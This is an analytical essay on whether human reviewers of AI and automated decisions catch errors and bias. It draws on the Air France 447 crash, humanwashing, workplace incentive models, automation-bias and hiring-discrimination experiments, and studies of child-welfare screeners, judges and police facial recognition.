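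Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and without valid readings the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of the junior pilots pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Pilots recover from this condition, called a stall, by lowering the nose, but the aircraft's design made this hard to work out. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one stage one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The angle of the wings became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

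The official report discussed training and the aircraft's feedback to the crew as well as the pilots' responses, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft, and CNN mentioned this only in the second half of its story. American rules also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and certification standards count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish argues that designers, managers and regulators shared control over what happened, while the crew took most of the blame. She doesn't claim that the pilots were blameless, since they should have had enough time and knowledge to recover.

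On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash, rejecting the defence that only the pilots' errors had caused it. The court faulted Airbus for underestimating the danger of the sensor failures and informing airlines too slowly, and Air France for poor training and for giving too little weight to similar incidents its crews had experienced. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

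So an institution can't always avoid liability by blaming its operators. But the conviction took 17 years, and each company's fine of €225,000, the maximum, is less than €1,000 per death. The conviction may also be overturned, since both companies said they would appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

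Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The public heard about the overdoses nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a highly publicised accident. If she is right, the crumple zone may matter less in hiring and benefits than in arrests and crashes. Wrongful rejections come to light slowly, if at all, and people may then find nobody to blame.

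She also notes that automation has made flying much safer. A crumple zone can therefore exist in a system that works well overall. It is evidence about how people assign blame, not about whether the pilot was useful.

### Humanwashing

Institutions can also use a human reviewer to reassure people before anything has gone wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing. They use the term for talk of human involvement that puts an AI system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They think the law has encouraged it. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved in theirs.

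They object mainly to the word "loop". It made literal sense in early work on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, where sensors sent information to an operator, the operator sent instructions back, and the vehicle moved. Most decision systems have no such return path. A loan officer who approves a refusal, for example, usually never learns whether it was right. In ordinary speech, someone who says "keep me in the loop" wants information and doesn't expect to have to act. So a company can advertise a human in the loop and let its customers imagine that this person controls the system, when the role is closer to being kept informed.

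Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether any work has demonstrated it. If the human has no evident effect, they say, the claim of human oversight is likely to be humanwashing. The question is good, but the verdict is harsh, because a hospital with excellent reviewers whom nobody has studied would fail this test along with a company that pays someone to click "approve". They also don't document any particular company humanwashing, so it's hard to say how common the practice is. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses a term that fits more cases, "fictional human oversight", for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control while weakening actual control. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives, even if nobody means to deceive.

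### Would no reviewer be worse?

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in public before they use it. He says the answer is "certainly not" to let algorithms run without human oversight.

Evidence that reviewers are unreliable wouldn't justify removing them. A smoke alarm that wakes the household in half of all fires is well worth having, although it doesn't justify taking more risks with fire. Average accuracy can also hide what reviewers contribute. If a reviewer prevents five wrongful arrests and causes five short delays, the number of errors stays the same, but few people would call the review worthless.

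A fair test needs to compare a person alone, a person with the tool, and the tool alone. Three American studies come close.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In nearly 1,900 cases, the researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and about 25% after seeing it. Because the score never decided a case alone, the researchers calculated limits on how well it could have done by itself.

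In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues estimated which children Allegheny County's child welfare tool would have sent for investigation if nobody had been able to overrule it. They first found the tool more accurate than the workers who used it, but corrected data from the county reversed this result, and they no longer draw a conclusion about accuracy.

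*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in another child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, with or without a risk score, and decided whether to investigate. For legal and practical reasons, the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so here too the comparison with the algorithm alone is an estimate.

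| Study | Tool alone, compared with people using it | People using the tool, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | More errors, especially unnecessary cash bail | No improvement in accuracy |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Black–white gap in investigation rates of 17.9 percentage points instead of 7.1 | Gap of 7.1 points, against 7.8 before the tool arrived |
| Grimon and Mills | Probably worse for both children's safety and equity | 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury |

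In all three places, keeping the tool and removing the people would probably have made things worse on at least one important measure, which is strong evidence that reviewers are not worthless. But the Dane County judge did just as well without the tool, and the racial gap in Allegheny hardly changed after the tool was introduced. On these measures, the reviewers mainly prevented harm that the tool itself would have caused. This is close to what Green would predict, and the bail result isn't unusual. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and found that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

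The trial by Grimon and Mills is the best evidence that a person and a tool can do better together than either alone. The teams knew what the caller had just alleged, while the score drew on past records, so each added information that the other lacked. The teams also discussed every case, whereas few recruiters get to discuss each applicant with four colleagues.

All three tools were fairly simple statistical models. The one in Dane County used only age and nine factors about criminal history, so a judge could easily have relevant information that the tool didn't use. Much stronger AI may leave reviewers with less to add. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI brought gains where the AI was no better than the people, and losses where it was better. Similarly, Green thinks too much human involvement could worsen decisions that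 need little discretion, if a trustworthy algorithm can make them.

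## The case that an institution's aims shape what its reviewers do

Green's argument is mostly about how well people review. But one could still doubt that a capable, attentive and fully authorised reviewer protects the public, because she works for the organisation whose system she is checking. Her employer decides how many cases she gets, what she earns and whether she keeps her job. On this view, a reviewer mostly gives the institution another way to get what it already wanted.

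Suppose an airline uses AI to decide claims for compensation after delayed flights, and a reviewer must approve every decision. Compensation is €250 per claim, so the airline loses that amount when it pays an invalid claim and saves it when it refuses a valid one. Its reviewers can lean toward refusing valid claims even if the airline never orders them to.

If an institution's aims shape what its reviewers do, two companies with the same software and equally able reviewers could treat the public differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is consistent with this possibility. It treats the organisation as one of three influences on how far people over-rely on a machine, along with the user and the technical design.

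### How the employer's aims reach the reviewer

Workload is the easiest channel to quantify. In a made-up example, the airline's reviewer has to clear 240 claims in a 480-minute day, or one every two minutes. The AI gets 5% of them wrong, which is 12 claims. At that pace she notices 40% of the errors and overrides 75% of those she notices, so she corrects 30% of the errors. With 60 claims a day, she has eight minutes for each, notices 80% of the errors and overrides all of those, so she corrects 80%.

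But at the slower pace she meets only three errors a day and corrects 2.4 of them, fewer than before. To get the full benefit, the airline needs four reviewers:

| | One fast reviewer | Four slower reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 240 | 240 |
| Minutes per claim | 2 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions | 12 | 12 |
| Corrected | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Left uncorrected | 8.4 | 2.4 |

If a reviewer costs €300 a day, the three extra reviewers cost €900 and correct six more errors, or €150 per error. It makes sense for the airline to spend €150 to stop a wrong payment of €250, but not to discover that it owes a passenger another €250, unless the refusal would have cost it something later. So it has a reason to review payments slowly and refusals fast.

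Pay and promotion can have the same effect. The airline might pay reviewers bonuses for clearing claims, or promote the fastest to supervise the rest. An employer could also set a target for how closely staff follow the AI's output, as plaintiffs accuse an American health insurer of doing, or judge its editors by audience figures.

Discipline may affect far more people than those who receive it. If one reviewer gets a written warning for paying a fraudulent claim, her colleagues will probably hear about it. They are much less likely to hear of anyone getting a warning for refusing a valid claim, because the airline learns of that mistake only if the passenger persists.

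Employers also decide which choices need a justification. Accepting the AI's decision might take one click, while an override takes a written explanation and a supervisor's signature. If the extra steps take ten minutes, a reviewer with two minutes per claim falls five claims behind each time she disagrees. This doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing. The Allegheny hotline workers resisted many wrong scores despite such a rule. The rule can also do some good, since having to explain an override may restrain a prejudiced reviewer. But an employer who wanted only careful decisions would have some reason to ask for explanations of acceptances too.

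Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. An airline that audits only its payments will find only wrong payments, and its reviewers will learn to look for those. If the institution doesn't define errors, reviewers may choose their own definition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly, and others concentrated on being fair in borderline cases. A student graded too low would therefore do better with some reviewers than with others. The participants said they needed to understand their responsibilities more clearly, and at a company the employer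 would normally explain these.

An institution's influence through hiring is the hardest kind to see from outside. An institution can give the job to experienced specialists or to cheaper staff who know little about the subject. It can also choose people who share its priorities, and reviewers who don't share them may leave. After a few years, the remaining reviewers may truthfully say that nobody pressures them. Some professionals in the hiring study by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests first, which suggests that employers don't always need to apply pressure.

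### When the employer can measure speed but not scrutiny

An employer who pays for speed may unintentionally reduce scrutiny. The economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) developed the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In the model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, working on each until the tiredness or tedium of doing a little more would cancel out the extra pay.

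Suppose the airline can count the claims its reviewer clears but can't tell how carefully she reads them, so it pays her a fixed wage plus a bonus for speed. Extra scrutiny earns her nothing, but she will still do some, because most people do some careful work for no extra pay. Since careful reading takes time and reduces her bonus, she does less of it than she would on a flat wage.

The bonus that serves the employer best is then:

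bonus = (value of speed − k × value of scrutiny) ÷ (1 + risk)

The two values are what one more unit of speed or scrutiny is worth to the employer. The letter k stands for the scrutiny the reviewer gives up for each extra unit of speed. The risk term is larger when the count of cleared claims depends heavily on luck and the reviewer dislikes uncertain pay.

Suppose a unit of speed is worth €10 to the airline and a unit of scrutiny €12, and the reviewer gives up half a unit of scrutiny for each unit of speed. Ignoring risk, the best bonus is €4 for each unit of speed (10 − 0.5 × 12). If scrutiny were worth €20, the best bonus would be zero. The model can therefore explain why firms pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond strongly to a bonus. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* mentions teachers as a case where it may be best to avoid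 strong incentives, because bonuses for one task draw effort away from another that is hard to measure.

Both terms in the formula measure value to the employer, so a passenger's loss counts only if it eventually harms the airline. If wrongly refused passengers never complain, scrutiny of refusals may be worth nothing to the airline, and the best bonus is the full €10. A generous reward for speed may therefore mean that the airline wants scrutiny but has designed its pay badly, in which case better measurement would help, or that it has little use for scrutiny and the pay is working as intended.

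A flat salary doesn't necessarily remove a reviewer's incentive to work fast. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from pay for performance to a broader view in which firms also make extensive use of non-financial instruments. An airline that pays all its reviewers the same but dismisses any who clear fewer than 240 claims a day still rewards speed.

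### What reviewers have to answer for

Money isn't the only incentive. Psychologists have found that what people expect to have to justify can change how carefully they check a machine.

Much of this work used a simplified flight simulator, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid told them when to press a button. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

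In one experiment with 80 students, those with an aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.2 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen.

In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that students made no fewer errors when they were told in training that they must verify the aid's instructions, saw the word "Verify" with each one, or worked with a second crew member. Students taught about the typical errors followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those given ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not announce.

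In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used the same kind of task but held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions, how fast they responded, or how well they tracked the target. Another group wasn't accountable for anything. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Those accountable for speed or tracking showed no such improvement.

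This experiment is the most direct evidence for the third view. Every group had a human in the loop and the same fallible aid, but the error rate depended on the goal the experimenters set. Still, the participants were students in a short simulation where mistakes harmed nobody, so we can't infer from the result how large the effect would be in a claims office. Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

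Who people must answer to also matters. A chapter on intelligence analysts from the US National Academies defines accountability through the question "Who must answer to whom for what". Skitka and her colleagues varied what people had to answer for, while the psychologist Philip Tetlock varied whom they had to answer to. In one of his 1983 studies, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises, people had to justify their opinions to someone else. If they knew that the other person was liberal or conservative, they shifted their stated positions towards that person's views, and their thinking became no more complex. If they didn't know the person's views, they kept their positions, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate criticism.

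Most employees know roughly what their boss wants, so they resemble the people who shifted. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) adds that people in this position may rationalise their earlier decisions more often. An employer who wants independent judgement might therefore do better to have reviewers answer to someone whose preferences they can't guess.

Reviewers in the same company may decide differently if they report to different bosses. *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, starts from the observation that research staff tend to favour their supervisors' analytical style, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgement. Having to justify a decision can strengthen each group's attachment to its own approach. If the same happens at the airline, reviewers who report to finance will probably treat a doubtful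 claim differently from those who report to customer service.

### How reviewers can bias an unbiased system

In the workload example, reviewers missed errors of every kind. They can also correct errors unevenly. Imagine that the airline's AI makes 200 errors, 100 wrong payments and 100 wrong refusals, so it favours neither side. Reviewers notice 60% of both. They correct 90% of the wrong payments they notice but only 30% of the wrong refusals, because their manager complains about money going out and rarely hears from refused passengers. These numbers are again only an illustration:

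| | Wrong payments | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the AI | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed | 60 | 60 |
| Corrected | 54 | 18 |
| Left uncorrected | 46 | 82 |

The software's errors were unbiased before review, costing the airline €25,000 and saving it €25,000. The reviewers introduced a bias in the airline's favor. After review, the errors cost it €11,500 and saved it €20,500, leaving it €9,000 ahead at its passengers' expense.

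Passengers are still better off with review than without it, because 18 of them get money the AI had refused them. Total errors fall from 200 to 128, so a count of errors alone would correctly show an improvement. The case for removing the reviewers would be stronger if they also overturned correct decisions to pay. If they did so for more than 18 passengers, more people would be wrongly refused money than if the AI had decided alone.

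Training the reviewers to notice more errors would make the results more lopsided. If they noticed 90% of both kinds of error and acted on them as before, 19 wrong payments and 73 wrong refusals would remain. Passengers would gain a little, but the gap between wrong refusals and wrong payments would widen from 36 to 54.

### Fictional human oversight

In fictional human oversight, a reviewer has no real capacity for independent judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* traces this problem to the organisation as well as to human psychology. Under organisational pressure, people and AI systems adapt to each other, and reviewers can end up just confirming what the AI produces.

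The article proposes measuring the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and how often reviewers override or escalate recommendations that matter for safety. It also recommends minimum review times for safety-critical decisions and organisational protection for reviewers.

This account has no new data on how common such arrangements are, but it gives a practical way to look for them. It would probably identify the airline reviewer who has two minutes per claim and misses most errors. It would be less effective at identifying the reviewers who correct wrong payments but let wrong refusals stand, because they can judge independently, notice 60% of errors, and override the AI 72 times. To expose them, an auditor would have to plant wrong payments and wrong refusals separately and compare how many of each the reviewers corrected.

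### Ethics, reputation and liability

Many reviewers belong to professions with standards of their own, and there is some evidence that these standards can matter more than the employer's demands. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, professional pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable didn't significantly change how well they did. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation also checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same association among students.

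It's unclear how much of this was due to the feeling of accountability itself. The link comes from comparing pilots after the event, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots also have unusually good reasons to be careful. A real pilot who trusts a faulty instrument may die along with the passengers and can lose a licence that the airline doesn't control, while a claims reviewer who trusts a faulty refusal risks neither. So professional ethics is a better answer for doctors and pilots than for much of the office work in which companies use AI.

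Reputation and liability make scrutiny more valuable to the employer. In the example above, the airline spends €150 on review for each extra error it corrects, and if the error is a wrong refusal it also pays the passenger €250, for a total of €400. Suppose an uncorrected wrong refusal costs the airline €1,000 in compensation, legal fees and bad publicity if the passenger pursues a claim. If one passenger in ten does, the expected cost is €100, and the airline saves money by leaving the error alone. If half of them do, the expected cost is €500, so the airline saves money by reviewing carefully and correcting the error.

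The threat of liability is therefore strongest where people know that something has gone wrong and have the means to complain. It might even discourage overrides, if a company's lawyers worry that a mistaken override will be harder to defend than a mistake made by following the system.

The employer's interests and the public's often don't conflict. A company generally wants capable staff, so a recruiter who advances a good applicant despite a bad grade is doing what her employer wants. The third view is strongest where the institution loses little from errors or profits from them.

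### When the institution's aims are public values

Pressure from an employer may be desirable when the institution exists to serve the public. The child protection agency that Grimon and Mills studied aimed to keep children safe, and nobody would want its social workers to be more independent of that aim.

An employer's control can also restrain a reviewer's own prejudices. The American judges who treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score were using their discretion. If a court tracked its judges' overrides by the defendant's race and questioned the gaps, it would impose an institutional aim on the judges and better protect defendants' rights.

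Speed and savings can be public values too. A family waiting for benefits needs a quick decision as well as a correct one. If an agency's only reviewer handles 240 applications a day, and the agency cuts that load to 60 without hiring anyone, 180 more families will join the queue every day. Hiring three more reviewers would prevent this, but the money might have to come from the benefits themselves.

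So review can succeed even when it serves the institution. But good aims don't remove the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because a public agency may find scrutiny as hard to measure as an airline does. Its director may want fair decisions, but if the only figure she sees each month is the number of closed files, her caseworkers have a reason to hurry.

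## Whether reviewers notice wrong or discriminatory output

The airline examples used made-up rates, with reviewers noticing between 40% and 90% of the AI's errors, but measured rates vary just as widely. People solving puzzles with a chatbot accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers. At a child welfare hotline, by contrast, risk scores that were far too low made almost no difference to whether workers sent the most serious cases for investigation. Whether reviewers notice errors seems to depend a lot on what they know besides the AI's output.

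### Choosing between applicants in Italy and Germany

The hiring screen with applicants A and B comes from an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, with small amounts of real money at stake (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

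The applicants were 528 members of the public. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers and got 61 sums right on average. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points that then grew to 300. A recruiter earned four points for each sum the chosen applicant got right, minus a wage of 100 points, and a banker earned whatever the chosen borrower repaid. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

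Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

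The warning had no visible effect. Professionals followed the discriminatory grades as often as the fair ones, and rated the two systems as equally fair. But they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they found algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

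This cost the professionals money. With the generic AI, the applicants they hired had solved 59.9 sums on average, which earned each recruiter about €6.00. If recruiters had always taken the AI's advice, their hires would have averaged 64.8 sums and earned them about €6.85. Following the fair AI would have meant hires who averaged 61.2 sums and pay of about €6.23. So a recruiter who cared only about pay had a reason to follow the discriminatory system more closely than the fair one.

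The professionals ignored much of the advice but still picked up its bias. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The published paper presents this reversal as a general result, but the full report describes the overall effect as a weaker bias against men and shows the reversal among male professionals. The generic AI evidently pushed choices towards men, though it's less clear that it reversed the whole group's preference. It also pushed choices against Italians.

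Even a weak influence from an AI's grades can bias hiring if it always favors the same group. Suppose recruiters choosing between an equally good man and woman pick the woman 52 times in 100. If the AI's grades switch five of those choices to the man, the recruiters pick the woman 47 times. As a group they now prefer men, although nobody has obviously deferred to the AI.

The fair AI didn't remove the professionals' own biases either. German professionals preferred German applicants both when they decided alone and when they used the fair AI. People who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality acted on that preference about as much with either AI as without one.

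That last result is partly reassuring, because the economist T. A. Khan had argued that even an unbiased AI could make discrimination worse by correcting errors that sometimes protect people from prejudice. Suppose a woman would produce 7 units of work and a man 6, and a prejudiced recruiter will hire the woman only if she would produce at least 2 more than the man. With an accurate AI, he learns that the gap is 1 and hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge their output as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The researchers looked for this effect and didn't find it.

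The professionals had the authority to reject any grade, which is one of the four conditions for a reviewer to correct an error. They used it constantly, but their overrides didn't target the discriminatory grades. A company that saw its recruiters disagree with the software so often might wrongly conclude that they were scrutinising it carefully.

However, the experiment left out most of what is supposed to make a human reviewer useful. By design, the AI used only the six characteristics on the screen, so the professionals had no information about an applicant that the AI lacked. Their unaided choices were no better than random. The result is good evidence that people don't reliably filter discrimination out of a set of grades, even after a warning, but much weaker evidence about a recruiter who has read the applicants' CVs and spent half an hour with each of them.

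### Thirteen interviews

The researchers then interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, asking them to think aloud while they chose between applicants and reacted to biased recommendations. The interviewees generally saw their job as representing their employer's perspective and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One finance professional asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and answered, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

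An employer's rules can also discourage discrimination. One recruiter described non-discrimination as more or less an obligation in hiring now. But most interviewees didn't know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems, even though 71% of the professionals in the main experiment said their company had a diversity policy.

These interviews support the view that institutions' aims shape what reviewers do, but they can't show how common such deference is. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for the public, states that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness", but there were only 13 of them, all volunteers, and the researchers chose not to publish counts of who said what. The professionals also might not act as they said they would, whether they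 said they would put the bank first or resist, because in the experiment, how much people said they had relied on the AI had no significant relation to how often they followed it.

### Biased advice about equally good applicants

The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, age and several other ways, but those in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) were equally qualified. The researchers asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés from white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. Some participants saw recommendations that imitated those of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The researchers varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

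The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI's recommendations were biased, they chose the favoured applicants up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a later study of bias in language models. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* notes that they mirrored even moderate biases. Kyra Wilson told HR Dive that people were "perfectly willing to accept" bias unless it was obvious.

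Biases of this kind also occur outside the laboratory. *BiasLab* cites an audit in which language models that screened résumés favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases.

The two experiments differed in many ways, so it's hard to say exactly why these participants followed the AI so much more than the European professionals did. One likely reason is that their applicants were equally good, so participants had no other basis for choosing and lost nothing by taking the advice. A banker who thinks high earners repay more has a reason to reject it.

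Equal qualifications also make the bias nearly impossible to notice from a single case. When a participant picks white applicants over equally qualified Black ones nine times out of ten, the pattern is discriminatory, but no single choice is an identifiable mistake.

### Cognitive surrender

In the hiring experiments, there was often no right answer that a participant could have worked out. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people using questions that do have a right answer. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test and are designed to prompt a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

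Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with a chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without AI (77% against 65%), and getting more wrong answers didn't significantly reduce their confidence.

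Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of constructing one's own. The 79.8% probably overstates the AI's influence, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure because access to the AI and the timing of its errors were both randomized.

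These results also give a rough idea of when a person with the final say adds anything. If the AI is right with probability p, the share of questions that people with access to it answer correctly is

0.315 + 0.395 × p

People who can consult the AI do better than people without it as long as the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. Above about 52%, the AI does better alone than with a person deciding. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would answer only 67% of the questions correctly. Much of that loss comes from people who never consulted the AI, and the calculation assumes that they would treat a reliable AI as they treated this one. Still, these people accepted most of the bad advice they received and missed out on a lot of good advice.

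The other two experiments tested whether working conditions matter. In one, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They didn't follow wrong advice any more often once they had asked for it (72% of the time, against 75% without a deadline), but those who rejected it rarely found the right answer themselves. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one in about 20% of cases across the three experiments, but in only about 6% under time pressure. A short deadline may therefore leave reviewers able to doubt the AI's answer but less able to correct it.

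The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. This more than doubled the rate at which they rejected wrong advice, from 20% to 42%. It also raised the share of correct answers:

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Question without access to AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
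| AI available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

So people surrender less to AI when they have a reason to check it. This fits the flight simulator experiment, in which students held accountable for accuracy made fewer errors. But in the experiment with money and feedback, people given both still followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, and did nearly 19 percentage points worse with a wrong AI available than with no AI. That experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

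People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who did well on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. An employer could in principle choose reviewers with this in mind, though people who enjoy effortful thinking may not want repetitive work such as approving insurance claims.

### Hotline workers, judges and police

The strongest evidence that reviewers can notice errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County's screening tool. The tool scores each call from 1 to 20. The riskiest calls also get a "mandatory screen-in" label, so a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using thousands of calls from before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016.

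Workers were very good at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, but only around 30% when it wasn't. Of the calls that should have had the mandatory label, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

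The workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that carried the mandatory label by mistake. This was lower than the 66% for all calls with the label, so they had some sense of which labels were wrong. The need for a supervisor's approval may partly explain why they still investigated so many mislabeled calls. They may also have feared missing an abused child much more than ordering a needless visit.

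A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with the proper data, though even that score could have been inaccurate for a given family. But the results of the investigations suggest that the workers had noticed real problems. When they ordered investigations of calls scored between 11 and 15, the social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of those with scores that were too low, and in 15% of the others.

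Reviewers in other settings have caught a different kind of error. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. In violent crime cases, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Judges often disagree with algorithms for reasons other than noticing an error. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied courts that gave judges a risk score to consult at sentencing. The judges changed their sentences in response, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they had other objectives. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac add that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

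In simulations for the same version, Stevenson and Doleac found that if judges had always followed the recommendations, racial disparities might have increased slightly, and defendants under 23 would have fared considerably worse compared with older ones. Young people reoffend more, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending will score them as riskier, while a judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. If judges departed from the recommendations for that reason, they were doing what defenders of human discretion want, even though it worked partly against the tool's purpose.

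The evidence from bail decisions in Kentucky is less favourable to judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright, who found that the gap in bail outcomes between Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced a risk tool. One cause was that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. Another was that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more than judges elsewhere. This difference between counties could widen the gap even if every judge treated the defendants in their own court equally, because white defendants were more likely to appear before a judge who accepted a recommendation to release them.

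London police gave too much credit to matches in their trials of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Fussey and Murray (2019) examined 42 matches in an independent report on the trials. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the people stopped were the wrong person.

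The officers probably spared some people a stop by rejecting more than a third of the matches. But most of the matches they accepted and could check were wrong. The identity check limited the harm by giving officers a second source of information that didn't depend on how similar two faces looked. Police in Detroit took no such step before arresting a man solely because of a match.

### What helps reviewers notice errors

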